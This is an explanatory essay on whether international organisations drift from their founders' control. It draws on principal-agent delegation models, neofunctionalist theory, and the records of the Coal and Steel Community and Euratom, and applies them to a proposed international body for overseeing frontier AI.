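# Do international bodies drift from their founders' control? Theory, the nuclear and chemical record, and the case of AI

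## What drift means and how it differs from authorised change

An international organisation is a body that states create by treaty to do work on their behalf, such as lending to governments in trouble or checking that nuclear material stays in civilian use. It has a permanent staff, a head and a budget. The founding states keep the formal power to instruct it, but their ministers and diplomats see only a small part of the staff's daily work. As a result, the organisation's work may move away over the years from what its members agreed, which is commonly called drift. Political scientists disagree about how often this happens and what counts as drift.

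The question now arises for artificial intelligence. In September 2026, 22 political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published. They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards for the most capable AI systems, enable verification, and convene states when a system crosses a capability threshold. The call is not binding and creates no agency, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Norway's prime minister, who launched the call with Finland's president, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a framework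 that would include independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

A body of this kind would know things that its members cannot easily check. Its staff would test models that most governments have never had access to, using methods that few ministries could repeat. According to allAfrica, Guterres pointed out that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Such a government would have to take the body's findings more or less on trust, and would probably be slow to notice if they became biased.

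### How a treaty body is put together

The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) are both inspectorates set up in the usual way. A treaty defines each one's mandate, meaning its tasks and powers, and member states can add to it through later decisions.

The OPCW has three organs. All members sit in the Conference of the States Parties, a smaller Executive Council handles business between the Conference's sessions, and the Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff, under a Director-General. According to the OPCW, the Conference elects the Council, appoints the Director-General, adopts the programme and budget, and decides how much each state pays. The programme also fixes the number of inspections, so states decide this in advance. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference oversees both the Council and the Secretariat and may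 issue guidelines to either.

The staff's formal share seems more modest. India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, writes in *Technical Secretariat* that the Secretariat carries out the treaty's verification measures, helps the other two organs, and performs any functions they delegate to it. But the Secretariat also prepares the programme and budget that the Conference then adopts.

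The IAEA works in a similar way. Under its Statute, a General Conference of all members meets every year (Article V), and a Board of Governors sits between the Conference and the staff. The Board appoints the Director General with the General Conference's approval (Article VII). The Director General drafts the budget estimates, and the Board submits them to the General Conference. The Conference either approves them or returns them to the Board with recommendations, and the Board must then submit new ones (Article XIV).

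States formally control an international body's mandate, money and appointments, but its staff write the first drafts of many of the documents. Delegates vote on budget estimates drafted by the secretariat, which knows the work better than they do.

### Technical authority

A secretariat's greatest influence may come from its technical authority, which does not appear in voting records. Technical authority is the power to make findings of fact, set technical standards or carry out inspections that states then act on.

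In a hypothetical case, inspectors visit a chemical plant and swab a drain. Two laboratories find a compound that forms when a nerve agent breaks down, and the director-general reports this to the governing board. Within a week, a dozen members have expelled the host state's ambassadors. The chemists chose which drain to swab, how faint a trace to count as a detection, and whether to write "shows" or "is consistent with", though they had no part in deciding the expulsions. Nobody on the board can redo the analysis, so a bias in any of those choices would directly affect the members' diplomatic decisions.

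The institution described in the September call would have the same sort of authority. If states are to convene when a model crosses a capability threshold, whoever establishes that a model has crossed it in effect decides when states meet. Governments have not yet negotiated the thresholds.

### Delegation, slack and drift

The vocabulary for these problems comes from principal-agent theory, which economists and scholars of domestic politics use to study what happens when one party acts for another. In *Delegation under anarchy* (2006), Hawkins, Lake and colleagues applied it to states and the organisations they create.

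Delegation, in their definition, is a conditional grant of authority that empowers an agent to act on a principal's behalf. The grant is limited in time or scope, and the principal can revoke it. Suppose forty states sign a treaty that lets an AI inspectorate test large models for ten years, but keep the right to end the arrangement sooner. The states, acting together, are the principal, and the inspectorate is their agent.

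A principal must both grant an agent authority and be able to revoke it. The US Congress can remove a president by impeachment, but that power alone does not make it the president's principal. Congress is a principal only where it has authorised the president to make decisions on its behalf, such as on environmental regulations, and can take that authority back. By the same test, an AI company that opens its models to the inspectorate is a third party, even if the inspectors depend heavily on its goodwill. Third parties can still have great influence, and Hawkins and colleagues expect them to seek it either through the principals or by approaching the agent directly.

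Agency slack is independent action by the agent that the principal does not want. In the invented inspectorate, say the members have asked for full test results and the staff send summaries. Slack comes in two forms, and this one act could be either:

- It is shirking, the agent's minimising of effort, if the staff send summaries because the full files take weeks to prepare.
- It is slippage, a shift of policy away from what the principal prefers and towards what the agent prefers, if the staff fear that full results would lead members to relax a standard which the staff want to keep strict.

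A delegate who receives the thin file cannot tell which of the two has happened. Slippage also does not require bad motives. The theory does not assume that agents are selfish, and the official who holds back the results may sincerely believe that the strict standard saves lives.

Drift, in the narrow sense, is slack that persists or accumulates, so that the body's work moves away from what its member states agreed. Providing only summaries for a year, when the treaty promised something fuller, is slack. It becomes drift if it continues for six years, by which time new delegates suppose that the treaty only ever promised summaries.

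Capture is a separate failure, in which one member or an outside party steers the body's work towards its own aims, against what the members agreed. For example, the state that lends the inspectorate its computers might arrange for its own companies' models to be inspected last. That would be capture even if every inspector worked hard and had no agenda.

None of these terms means freedom of action. Discretion is freedom that the principals grant on purpose, by stating a goal and leaving the means to the agent. Autonomy is the room for manoeuvre that remains after the principals have put their controls in place, and they cannot remove all of it. An agent can have much of one and little of the other. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other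 members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results.

### Four changes that share a name

Critics of international organisations make complaints that cannot all be true of the same body. Those who protested against the World Trade Organization in Seattle in 1999 saw it, the IMF and the World Bank as runaway bureaucracies. Others have called such organisations tools that powerful Western countries use against poor ones, while some American conservatives object that they fail to promote American interests. Still others say that many organisations once served their creators but later came under the control of other political actors. Hawkins and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the organisations themselves, which differ widely in what they do and how freely they do it. People probably also disagree because they confuse at least four different changes.

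Drift, in the narrow sense, occurs when an international body's staff pursue their own aims. The natural remedy is closer supervision by the members.

A body can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve one powerful member. Its staff may fully obey that state rather than the members as a whole. Closer supervision can make capture worse if the supervising state is the one that benefits, so it is important to distinguish capture from drift before proposing a remedy.

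Growth that the members authorise is a change of mandate. After thirty years a body may do work that its founders never imagined, even if recorded votes approved every step. Calling that drift confuses the founders' intentions with the members' decisions. The boundary is sometimes unclear. Staff may have written the proposal that the members adopted, or begun the work before seeking approval, in which case slippage preceded authorisation. A majority may also have approved the work over the objections of a minority, whose diplomats will keep calling it illegitimate.

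Lastly, the members' aims can change while the body keeps to its mandate. Suppose the forty states wrote their treaty around the size of training runs, and ten years later most of them worry about what small models do once companies connect them to power grids. Inspectors who still measure training runs are doing what the members agreed to, but no longer what most of them want. This is not slack, because the agent has not acted independently. The remedy is to amend the mandate. Whether an observer sees drift here depends on the baseline. The inspectorate looks as wayward as one pursuing its own agenda if the baseline is the members' current wishes, even though it has not departed from the treaty.

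To sort a historical episode into one of these kinds, it helps to ask who began the change, who authorised it, who objected, and whose aims it served.

| Kind of change | Who began it | Who authorised it | Who objected | Whose aims it served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pursue their own aims (drift) | The secretariat or its head | Nobody, or members only afterwards | Members with otherwise opposed interests | The staff's |
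| The body serves one member (capture) | That member, often informally | No organ of the members together | Most other members, if they notice | That member's |
| Members authorise new tasks | Staff or members | The conference or the board, on the record | An outvoted minority, if anyone | Those of the members in favour |
| Members' aims change, the body stands still | The members | Nobody; the old mandate stands | Members who want the body to adapt | The members' earlier aims |

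The rows are pure types, and real episodes will often fit partly into two of them. Some of the questions are also easier to answer from records than others. Authorisation is usually the easiest to establish, since conferences and boards keep minutes, although members sometimes approve a new activity only by passing a budget that includes it. Objections are easy to find, but interpreting them is harder. A state under inspection has every reason to accuse the inspectors of exceeding their mandate, so its protest alone proves little, but it deserves more weight if the state's rivals object to the same conduct. The hardest question is whose aims the change served, because staff seldom write down their motives and a new inspection power may suit the secretariat, the strongest member and most of the others at once.

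### Why drift is not always harmful

An international body can depart from its members' wishes without harming them, but scholars have not always defined autonomy in a way that allows for this. Büthe, in a review of *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, the volume that contains the 2006 chapter, describes autonomy as the range of actions an agent can take contrary to the principal's interests. In the chapter itself, autonomy can "benefit or undermine the principal". This wider definition fits a verifier better, because members create one to tell them things that some of them will not like.

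A verifier that never displeases a member is of little use even to members with nothing to hide, because its clean reports persuade nobody. Suppose, for illustration, that the members put the chance that a certain state is cheating at 10%. If an inspectorate clears every state, whatever it finds, their estimate stays at 10%. Now suppose that it accuses 80% of cheats and, by mistake, 5% of honest states. The members should then raise their estimate to 64% if it accuses the state, and lower it to about 2% if it clears the state. The clearance is informative only because the inspectorate could have made an accusation.

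Most displeasure of this kind does not indicate slack. The members collectively asked for honest findings, and the state that dislikes a particular finding is only one part of that collective principal. The harder cases are those in which the members collectively want something that would damage the body's work, such as when a board asks the director-general to withhold a report until after a summit. A director-general who publishes anyway acts against the principals' wishes, and doing so habitually is drift by definition, though it may also keep the body's later reports credible.

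That argument has a limit, because members cannot grant leeway for good uses only. An official who can override the board for the sake of the truth can also override it for a favourite policy, and states that come to expect this may cut the budget or decline to join. Control also has drawbacks. Principals must spend resources on contracts and supervision even when the agent is sincere, which Hawkins and colleagues count among the losses from delegation. Members lose even more when the agent is a verifier and they supervise it so tightly that it cannot release unwelcome findings, because its welcome findings then become useless to them too.

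## What formal models of delegation predict

Governments generally expect some slack before they sign a treaty. Hawkins and colleagues treat delegation as a bargain in which states weigh an international body's services against the losses they foresee, so states may delegate even if they are sure that the staff will sometimes disappoint them. These services include coordination, monitoring, credible commitments, dispute settlement and expertise, according to *A Political Economy of International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2021).

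Expertise is the most obvious reason to set up an inspectorate. Specialists who can test AI models are scarce, and one secretariat can test on behalf of forty governments that would otherwise each need their own team.

Governments also delegate because they do not trust themselves to keep a promise. *Keeping tabs on your cooperating partners* (Kleine 2018) recounts this explanation for the powers of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Member governments knew that special interests at home would tempt them to break their commitments, so they gave authority to a body that those interests could not easily influence. Disputes give states a similar reason to delegate. Two states that accuse each other of cheating will rarely accept each other's evidence, but both may accept a finding from a third party that neither controls.

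How much freedom the body needs depends on which of these reasons applies. A body that provides expertise can work under close instruction, but one that settles disputes or holds governments to their promises is useful only if the governments cannot overrule its decisions whenever they dislike them.

### One principal and one agent

Most formal models of delegation start from the agent's expertise. In 1977 the economist Bengt Holmström asked how much freedom a principal should give an agent who knows more but may have different goals. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) still begins its treatment of delegation with that question.

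The usual model places every possible policy on a line from 0 to 1. For the invented inspectorate of forty states, the line measures how strict a safety standard is. The right policy, θ, is the one the members would choose if they knew everything the inspectors know. Members know only that θ is equally likely to lie anywhere on the line, while the inspectors observe it exactly. The inspectors would like a policy of θ + b, where b is their bias. A positive b means they always want a somewhat stricter standard than the members would. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and its own ideal, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. For now, the members count as a single principal.

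Suppose b is 0.2. If the members decide without consulting the staff, their best choice is the midpoint, 1/2, and their average loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, about 0.083. If they leave the decision entirely to the staff, the policy is always 0.2 above the one they would choose if they knew θ, and their loss is b² = 0.04. Delegating to the biased staff therefore cuts the members' average loss by about half.

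A cap does better still. The members let the staff choose any policy up to a ceiling, c, and the staff run into it whenever θ is greater than c − b. The ceiling should equal the average of the right policies in those cases, which run from c − b to 1. Their average is c only if c = 1 − b, so the best ceiling here is 0.8. The members' loss then has two parts:

- When θ is below 0.6, the staff get their ideal policy and the members lose 0.04. This happens 60% of the time and adds 0.024 to the average loss.
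- When θ is above 0.6, the staff choose 0.8, which is at most 0.2 away from the right answer in either direction. These cases add 2b³/3, or about 0.005.

The total is about 0.029. For any bias b up to 1/2, the same sum is (1 − 2b)b² + 2b³/3, or b² − (4/3)b³. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) includes a short proof that no other rule the members could commit to does better, and credits the result to Holmström and to later work by Melumad and Shibano and by Alonso and Matouschek.

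Full delegation is worse than none once b² exceeds 1/12, or b exceeds about 0.29. A cap still beats a fixed policy until b reaches 1/2, when the optimal cap has also fallen to 1/2 and leaves the staff no useful choice.

| Staff bias (b) | Loss if members decide alone | Loss if staff decide freely | Loss under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
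| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

These thresholds depend on how uncertain the members are. If θ could lie anywhere on a line twice as long, the members' expected loss from guessing would be four times as large, and they would tolerate a bias of up to 0.58 before preferring to decide alone. Epstein and O'Halloran argued in 1994 that US legislators similarly weigh an agency's expertise against the risk of drift, and grant more discretion when they are more uncertain. By this logic, states that understand very little about advanced AI should accept quite biased inspectors.

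*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) points out that when θ is above 0.8, the members and the staff would both prefer a stricter standard than the cap allows. The members would lift the cap if they knew θ was that high. But the staff would also ask them to lift it at θ = 0.7, when the staff want 0.9 and the members do not. A secretariat's request for wider powers may therefore be honest, but the members cannot tell from the request alone.

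The same paper describes how a principal can keep biased experts useful by bundling two decisions. The principal fixes their sum and lets the agent choose the difference, which has some value however large the bias. An inspection budget works somewhat like this. If the members fix the total, inspectors who would like to inspect everything more cannot do so, but they can still use what they know to decide where to go.

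An inspectorate can often only report, which changes the calculation. Suppose that the members cannot check the report and set the policy themselves after reading it. With a bias of 0.2, the staff can credibly convey only whether θ is below or above 0.1, and the members respond with 0.05 or 0.55 respectively. At θ = 0.1 the staff's ideal is 0.3, which is equally far from both responses, so they have no reason to misreport on either side of the line. Any finer report would tempt them to exaggerate. The members' average loss is about 0.061, which is better than guessing but worse than letting the staff decide. Members can thus do worse by keeping the final decision than by delegating it, provided that they cannot check the findings. If a second laboratory can repeat the test, exaggeration becomes risky and the result no longer holds.

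### Several members with different aims

The forty states are separate principals with different ideal policies. Suppose three members have read the same evidence but still want different policies, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The secretariat has set the policy at 0.7, and the members can overrule it only by unanimous vote. The member at 0.8 will veto any reduction, and the other two will veto any increase, so the policy stays at 0.7. For the same reason, the members cannot agree to change any policy between 0.2 and 0.8. They can agree on a change only if the policy is outside that range, at 0.9 for example.

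Under majority rule, the members at 0.2 and 0.5 can outvote the third and move the policy down. The only policy that no majority would replace is 0.5, the middle member's position. The secretariat's discretion shrinks from 0.6 of the line to nothing, although nobody's preferences have changed.

This result depends on two conditions. First, the members must differ along a single line, because when several issues are at stake, majorities may keep replacing one policy with another without settling. Second, any member must be able to propose an alternative. If only the secretariat may draft proposals, and the policy falls back to 0.2 when a proposal fails, the middle member, at 0.5, will accept anything up to 0.8, which is as far from 0.5 as 0.2 is. European law-making restricts proposals in a milder way. According to Kleine, the governments can adopt a Commission proposal by majority together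 with the European Parliament, but need unanimity to amend it.

Disagreement among members therefore gives the staff more freedom, and the effect is strongest where the members can act only by consensus. Consistent with this prediction, Copelovitch (2010) found that the staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) gained autonomy when its five largest shareholders disagreed. How the members hold their authority also matters. Lyne and colleagues distinguish a collective principal, whose members agree on one contract with the agent, from multiple principals, who each have a separate contract with it. An AI inspectorate that depended on voluntary grants, each with its own conditions, would have multiple principals, even if its treaty provided for only one.

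Theorists differ over whether disagreement among states makes delegation more or less likely. Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate less as their preferences diverge, or if voting rules fail to match the distribution of power. Riquelme (2022), in *International Coordination and the Informational*, assumes that countries hold information the international body lacks and that the body mainly helps them coordinate. In that model, more disagreement makes countries keener to delegate, but too much uncertainty leads them to coordinate outside international organisations. If states delegate to gain expertise, by contrast, uncertainty should favour delegation. An AI body might fit either model, because its staff would know more than most member governments but perhaps less than the few whose companies build the most capable systems.

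Divisions among members also affect how honestly staff report to them. *A Servant of Two Masters* (Johns 2007) models when a bureaucrat with private information who serves several principals has reason to tell them the truth.

### Influence by single members

*Unilateral Influence on International Bureaucrats* (Urpelainen 2012) describes a problem that comes from member states and is as serious as the danger from staff discussed so far. States can reward or punish individual officials, and each does so for its own ends. If one state does this, others must spend resources to offset its influence, and the contest uses up resources even if their efforts cancel out.

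States that expect to lose a contest for influence over an international body may refuse to delegate at all, or may insist on a body with little autonomy even though they know its policies will be worse. Urpelainen's model also predicts that treaties will often favour institutionally weak states, which are at a disadvantage in that contest. Members can restrain a powerful state's influence only if the weaker states can credibly promise to compensate it. On this argument, weaker states would have to compensate the lead state for a treaty clause that kept its nationals out of an AI inspectorate's senior posts.

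Kleine argues that scholars' focus on bureaucratic drift has obscured this problem. On her account, states can manipulate a secretariat from inside through staff and money. This gives members additional ways to control the staff, so drift is less severe than the standard model predicts. But it also creates a new imbalance of information among the members. None of them knows how far the others' influence reaches, so they assume the worst and build up their own.

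Her main case is the European Commission, which she studied through German and EU archives, interviews with officials and published research. In the 1960s the German agriculture ministry complained to other ministries that France, Italy and the Netherlands kept close ties with their own citizens inside the Commission. A committee of senior officials discussed the complaint and recommended that Germany do the same. A more expensive contest followed under Jacques Delors, the French president of the Commission from 1985 to 1995. Other commissioners, who suspected his office of serving France, enlarged their own. By 1989 a commissioner had about 25 personal staff on average, up from 14 in the 1970s, and national governments paid some of the added staff.

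The remedies that Kleine describes resemble those of coalition governments, in which one party places a junior minister in a ministry that another party runs. An informal norm required a commissioner and the most senior civil servant in the same field to come from different countries. Romano Prodi, a later president, required each commissioner's office to include at least three nationalities, and its head or deputy head to come from a different country than the commissioner. Kleine suggests that the norm's purpose was to let states watch one another, rather than to achieve national balance, because it did not stop a commissioner and a deputy director-general in the same field from sharing a nationality.

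This evidence is suggestive, and Kleine presents it as a plausibility probe. She chose the Commission partly because its internal records are unusually open. The commissioners' offices also grew during the single market programme, which probably gave them more work regardless of their views of Delors. She expects the problem to be worst in large, complex bureaucracies and easier to see in lean ones that deal with few issues. An AI inspectorate might be small, but highly technical work could still make favouritism hard to spot.

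Influence of this kind need not harm anyone. In a body with many tasks, members sometimes tolerate each other's special influence over the tasks each values most. Such influence becomes capture, as defined earlier, when a member uses it against what the members agreed.

### Staff who lean towards the lead state without wanting to

Both accounts above need somebody with a policy aim, either an official or a government that pressures one. *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026) has since shown that neither is necessary. In its model, the staff of a development bank do not care what their projects achieve. They only want the board to approve as many as possible, and they dislike the wasted work and embarrassment of a rejection.

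In the model, each project has a developmental value, which the ordinary members care about, and a political value to the lead state. Everyone can see the political value, but the developmental value is uncertain. The staff receive a signal of the developmental value, and the signal's precision represents their expertise. The staff decide whether to recommend the project. If they do, they disclose their signal, and the members vote by weighted majority.

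The lead state's voting weight changes how many other votes a project needs. The United States holds about 16% of the votes at the World Bank, so a project it supports needs about 40% of the remaining votes to pass, and one it opposes needs about 60%. The staff therefore accept weaker evidence of developmental value when deciding whether to recommend projects the lead state likes, and demand stronger evidence for those it dislikes. Malis and colleagues call this shading. The lead state need not ask for anything, so a search of the files for improper instructions would find none.

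Projects that the lead state supports will turn out worse on average because of the staff's own rule for selecting what to recommend. An auditor of such a body therefore cannot treat their lower quality as proof that the lead state prefers bad projects or interfered with them.

Staff with better expertise shade their assessments less. If an assessment is precise enough, the members follow it and the lead state's votes matter less. With perfect knowledge, the staff ignore the lead state's wishes. The lead state may then leave, since it no longer gets anything from the body that it could not achieve alone. Malis and colleagues conclude that an organisation that depends on voluntary membership can be too expert to survive. They also find that as the lead state's share of the votes approaches half, other states no longer gain enough to join.

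The model concerns lending, so it applies to an inspectorate only by analogy. Staff who needed the board's approval for special inspections would presumably propose fewer against the lead state's friends. The prediction about departure seems less secure, because a lead state that mainly wants to catch its rivals cheating gains from accurate inspectors, at least until they inspect its own companies. The model also assumes that members can verify the staff's information afterward, so the staff disclose it fully and can bias decisions only through what they choose to propose. If nobody could repeat a body's tests, its staff might also bias the findings.

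### The World Bank test

Environmental reform at the World Bank was an early test of the principal-agent approach. Critics had long accused the Bank of financing destructive projects, and Nielson and Tierney (2003), in *Delegation to International Organizations*, used the theory to explain how it came to change its environmental policies. They argued that member governments can redirect such a body but struggle to do so while they disagree about what they want. Tamar Gutner replied in 2005 that the theory left much of the Bank's record unexplained, because states had given it conflicting tasks.

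The disagreement is about what a gap between mandate and performance proves. Suppose a bank must lend quickly for roads and dams and also protect forests. If it neglects the forests, its staff may be pursuing their own preference for lending, which is slippage. But they may be following the instruction that the bank's members enforce more strictly. The loans would be the same in both cases, so telling the two explanations apart requires evidence of which instructions the members backed with money or appointments.

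Voting records provide some evidence on whether the lead state could impose reform by itself. Between 1992 and 1996, according to a Congressional Research Service report that Malis and colleagues cite, US representatives at the multilateral development banks cast more than 100 votes against loans on environmental grounds, but the boards approved virtually all of those loans. This supports the view that a state needs a coalition to exercise control through the board. It does not rule out influence outside the boardroom, and more recent statistical work offers evidence of such influence. In *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, Liu (2026) used job advertisements to track what organisations do and found that those dominated by the United States turned away from climate work after the 2016 presidential election.

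### Predictions, and the origin of the bias

Each model implies a pattern that an outsider could look for in a body's records.

| Source of the problem | Pattern to expect | Pattern that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have a policy bias | Decisions err in one direction and pile up at the limit of the mandate | Errors fall on both sides, and staff rarely use their full powers |
| Members are divided | Staff act more freely when members disagree and can overrule them only by consensus | Freedom of action stays the same as members converge or voting rules change |
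| States compete for influence (Urpelainen; Kleine) | Members place nationals in key posts, and others respond in kind | Nationality has no bearing on decisions, and states ignore one another's appointments |
| Staff seek approval (Malis and colleagues) | Proposals favour the lead state, less so where staff are more expert | Proposals that the lead state supports and opposes meet the same standard of evidence |

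With a bias of 0.2 and the best cap, the model predicts that the staff will choose exactly the cap in 40% of cases. An inspectorate that constantly worked at the limit of its powers would fit this pattern, although a run of serious cases would look similar.

Some patterns fit more than one row. When the three members stood at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the staff held the policy at 0.7, the member at 0.8 was fairly content and the other two were not. The staff were pursuing their own aims, which the members' disagreement allowed them to do, but an observer could easily take this for capture by the member at 0.8.

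The models also rely on assumptions chosen for convenience. They assume, for instance, that members know how large the bias is and can calculate the right cap. Some recent papers require the principal to know less. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) drops the assumption that the principal can assign a probability to each policy that might be right, and *Random Cap* (2026) looks for rules that hold up under the least favourable information. In both, the principal may do best to draw the cap at random, which a treaty conference seems very unlikely to accept. *Random Cap* also acknowledges that a constant bias is a restrictive assumption, since the conflict between principal and agent may be larger in some situations than in others.

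The standard model also leaves out time, describing only a single decision, so it explains slack better than drift, which has to persist or accumulate. With a constant bias of 0.1, the members lose 0.01 under full delegation, however many years they leave the staff in charge. If the bias grew to 0.3, the loss would rise ninefold to 0.09, and the members would be better off without the body's advice. The model gives no way to judge whether such growth is likely.

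That is because b enters the model as a given. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the principal-agent approach itself implies no particular preferences, so each theorist must supply them. Malis and colleagues can do without a policy bias only by assuming that officials want their proposals approved. Ege's *What International Bureaucrats (Really) Want* (2020) examines how researchers treat the preferences of international staff and finds that systematic knowledge of those preferences is lacking. How large b is, and whether it grows as an organisation ages, depends on whether officials get their aims from their training, their careers or the organisation itself.

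## Theories that institutions develop aims of their own

The oldest attempt to explain where a secretariat's aims come from began with *The Uniting of Europe*, a case study of the European Coal and Steel Community by the political scientist Ernst Haas (1958). France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg opened the Community in July 1952 and gave it an executive, the High Authority. Haas used it to study how political communities form across borders. He defined integration as a process in which political actors in several countries shift their loyalties, expectations and activities toward a new centre.

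Haas's theory is called neofunctionalism because it revised the older functionalism of David Mitrany, in which an organisation's task determines its form. He gave more weight to the people inside the new institutions and to the interest groups around them. In *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964) he turned to a worldwide body, the International Labour Organization.

The theory assumes that institutions can "take on a life of their own" and gradually escape their creators' control, according to Niemann and Schmitter's summary in *Neofunctionalism* (2009). The institutions' employees seek more power by changing what governments believe to be in the national interest. The bias b in the delegation models does not affect the members' own aims, but Haas's officials also change those aims, so an auditor who compared the body's work with the members' current wishes might find no gap.

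### How spillover works

Functional spillover starts when states cannot finish a task within its original limits. A common steel market needs common freight rates, for example, because a railway that charges extra for foreign steel has much the same effect as a tariff. Governments must then either extend the common rules to transport or give up part of their original aim, and Haas expected them to extend the rules. Niemann and Schmitter add that a technical link has no effect until officials find it compelling. Officials are most likely to do so when the original aim matters a great deal to them and the two fields depend heavily on each other. Their example is free movement inside the EU. Once states planned to drop checks at their shared borders, each had a stake in its neighbours' decisions on visas and asylum. If governments knew of such a problem and lived with it for years, that would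 count against functional spillover.

Political spillover begins outside the new body, when firms, unions and parties find that it can help them, move part of their lobbying there, and press their own governments to give it more to do. Leon Lindberg, the other leading neofunctionalist, paid more attention to civil servants. Committee work brought thousands of national officials into frequent contact with one another and with Commission staff, and he thought this would get them used to looking for common solutions. The mechanism has failed if these groups and officials keep lobbying and negotiating for purely national ends, and turn to the common body only when it offers them money or protection.

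In cultivated spillover the staff take the lead. A secretariat that mediates between governments can assemble a package in which each government gives way on one subject and gains on another. The result may go further than the least willing member would have gone on any single point. Lindberg also expected the Commission to use its contacts with ministries and interest groups to win them over to its own objectives. The case for cultivated spillover would be weaker if governments repeatedly rejected staff proposals, or reached the same bargains without the staff's help.

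Governments still have to consent to each extension, so successful spillover is usually an authorised change of mandate rather than drift, even if the staff started it and spent years persuading the members.

In 1958 Haas thought the process was more or less automatic. He predicted a European political community before the end of the common market's twelve-year transition period. Neofunctionalists stopped making such predictions in the early 1960s. Rosamond objects in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies* that later scholars have read Haas in a static and stylised way. But the early version is the easiest to test, because it predicts what should have happened and roughly when.

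### The Coal and Steel Community

The High Authority had strong formal powers. It could fine firms, withhold funds and prohibit investments that depended on illegal subsidies, and it could set production quotas if the Council of Ministers declared a "manifest crisis". But Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, studied the Community's fifty years and found that members regularly ignored its rules.

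The French government kept controlling the domestic price of steel, in breach of the treaty. West Germany stalled on breaking up its concentrated steel industry, and the effort had ended by 1958. Italy kept its exemptions beyond the agreed five years. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that firms broke its rules on published prices more often than they kept them, and responded by allowing prices to deviate by up to 2.5%. Haas saw this as flexibility, while William Diebold, who wrote an early history of the Community, saw an institution that could not enforce its rules. French and Italian producers challenged the new margin, and the Court of Justice declared it illegal. Alter and Steinberg note the irony that only the High Authority was truly held to the rules.

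Discriminatory railway rates also survived, although freight is a standard example of a field to which integration in coal and steel should have spread. Governments rejected a proposal for a transport community.

The clearest test of cultivated spillover came when coal prices collapsed and the High Authority asked the members to declare a manifest crisis. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands wanted its help, but Germany, France and Italy refused in 1959 because they preferred to deal with the crisis nationally.

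The members did declare a manifest crisis in 1981, this time for steel, and the Commission, which had by then taken over the High Authority's work, imposed quotas on about 80% of steel products. Alter and Steinberg attribute the change mostly to events outside the institution. Demand had fallen permanently, national rescues had been expensive and had failed, and the United States was accusing European firms of selling steel abroad too cheaply. The treaty was also due to expire in 2002, so governments could grant extraordinary powers without worrying that the Commission would keep them. Industry and labour now had European associations that bargained with the Commission, much as Haas had hoped. Yet when steel slumped again in the early 1990s and firms asked for intervention, governments refused. The Community expired on schedule and attracted little attention.

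Neofunctionalists can reply that integration spread anyway, since the same six states founded the European Economic Community (EEC), which began work in 1958. But those states gave the EEC's Commission weaker means of enforcement than the High Authority had. The Commission could not fine governments that broke the rules, and could only seek a ruling that a member had failed in its obligations. Alter and Steinberg suggest that the High Authority's willingness to overlook violations may have made further integration more acceptable. If so, the Coal and Steel Community helped integration spread by staying weak, which is nearly the opposite of what Haas predicted.

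### Euratom

In March 1957, the six signed a second treaty in Rome, creating the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. Many people expected nuclear power to drive integration further than coal had. According to *The failure of Euratom*, an account by the Luxembourg documentation centre CVCE, France told its partners that it gave Euratom priority over the common market. The Suez crisis of 1956 had disrupted Europe's oil supplies, and three experts recommended in a report that nuclear power stations gradually replace coal- and oil-fired ones.

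Euratom had a Commission, a joint research centre, a supply agency for nuclear material and the right to make agreements with other countries. It was meant to help build a European nuclear industry, but its members wanted different things from it. CVCE's *The causes of the failure* describes France as intending to run its own military and energy programmes and seeing Euratom partly as a way of controlling Germany. French reactors ran on natural uranium, which France had. Its partners preferred the American design, which used enriched uranium, and bought both reactors and fuel from the United States. Germany refused to pay Euratom's prices for nuclear material because they were well above world prices.

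Étienne Hirsch, who headed Euratom's Commission from 1959, wanted it to use wide supranational powers. In 1961 he approached the United States on his own initiative, which offended President de Gaulle, and Hirsch's term was not renewed in 1962. Members also demanded that Euratom spend money in their countries in proportion to what they contributed, a principle called fair return, so the research centre was divided among Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany. *Rethinking Nuclear Integration* dates Euratom's crisis to 1965 and its stagnation to 1967–69, after which Euratom gave up on industrial policy and concentrated on research such as fusion. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)549* (2024) confirms that research programmes have continued under its management since 1959.

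Euratom also kept its safeguards. Chapter VII of the treaty requires the Commission to check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its declared use, and allows it to send inspectors. *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom)*, a summary of the treaty's present role, still refers to a "centralised monitoring system". The safeguards probably lasted because they met a demand, which the industrial programme never did. France wanted assurance about Germany, and the United States insisted on strict controls over the uranium it supplied. States that would not share a reactor programme still had reasons to want one another's material inspected. But sixty years of inspection did not lead them to hand over their nuclear industries, so the survival of this technical role is poor evidence for spillover.

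### Haas's retreat and the case for state control

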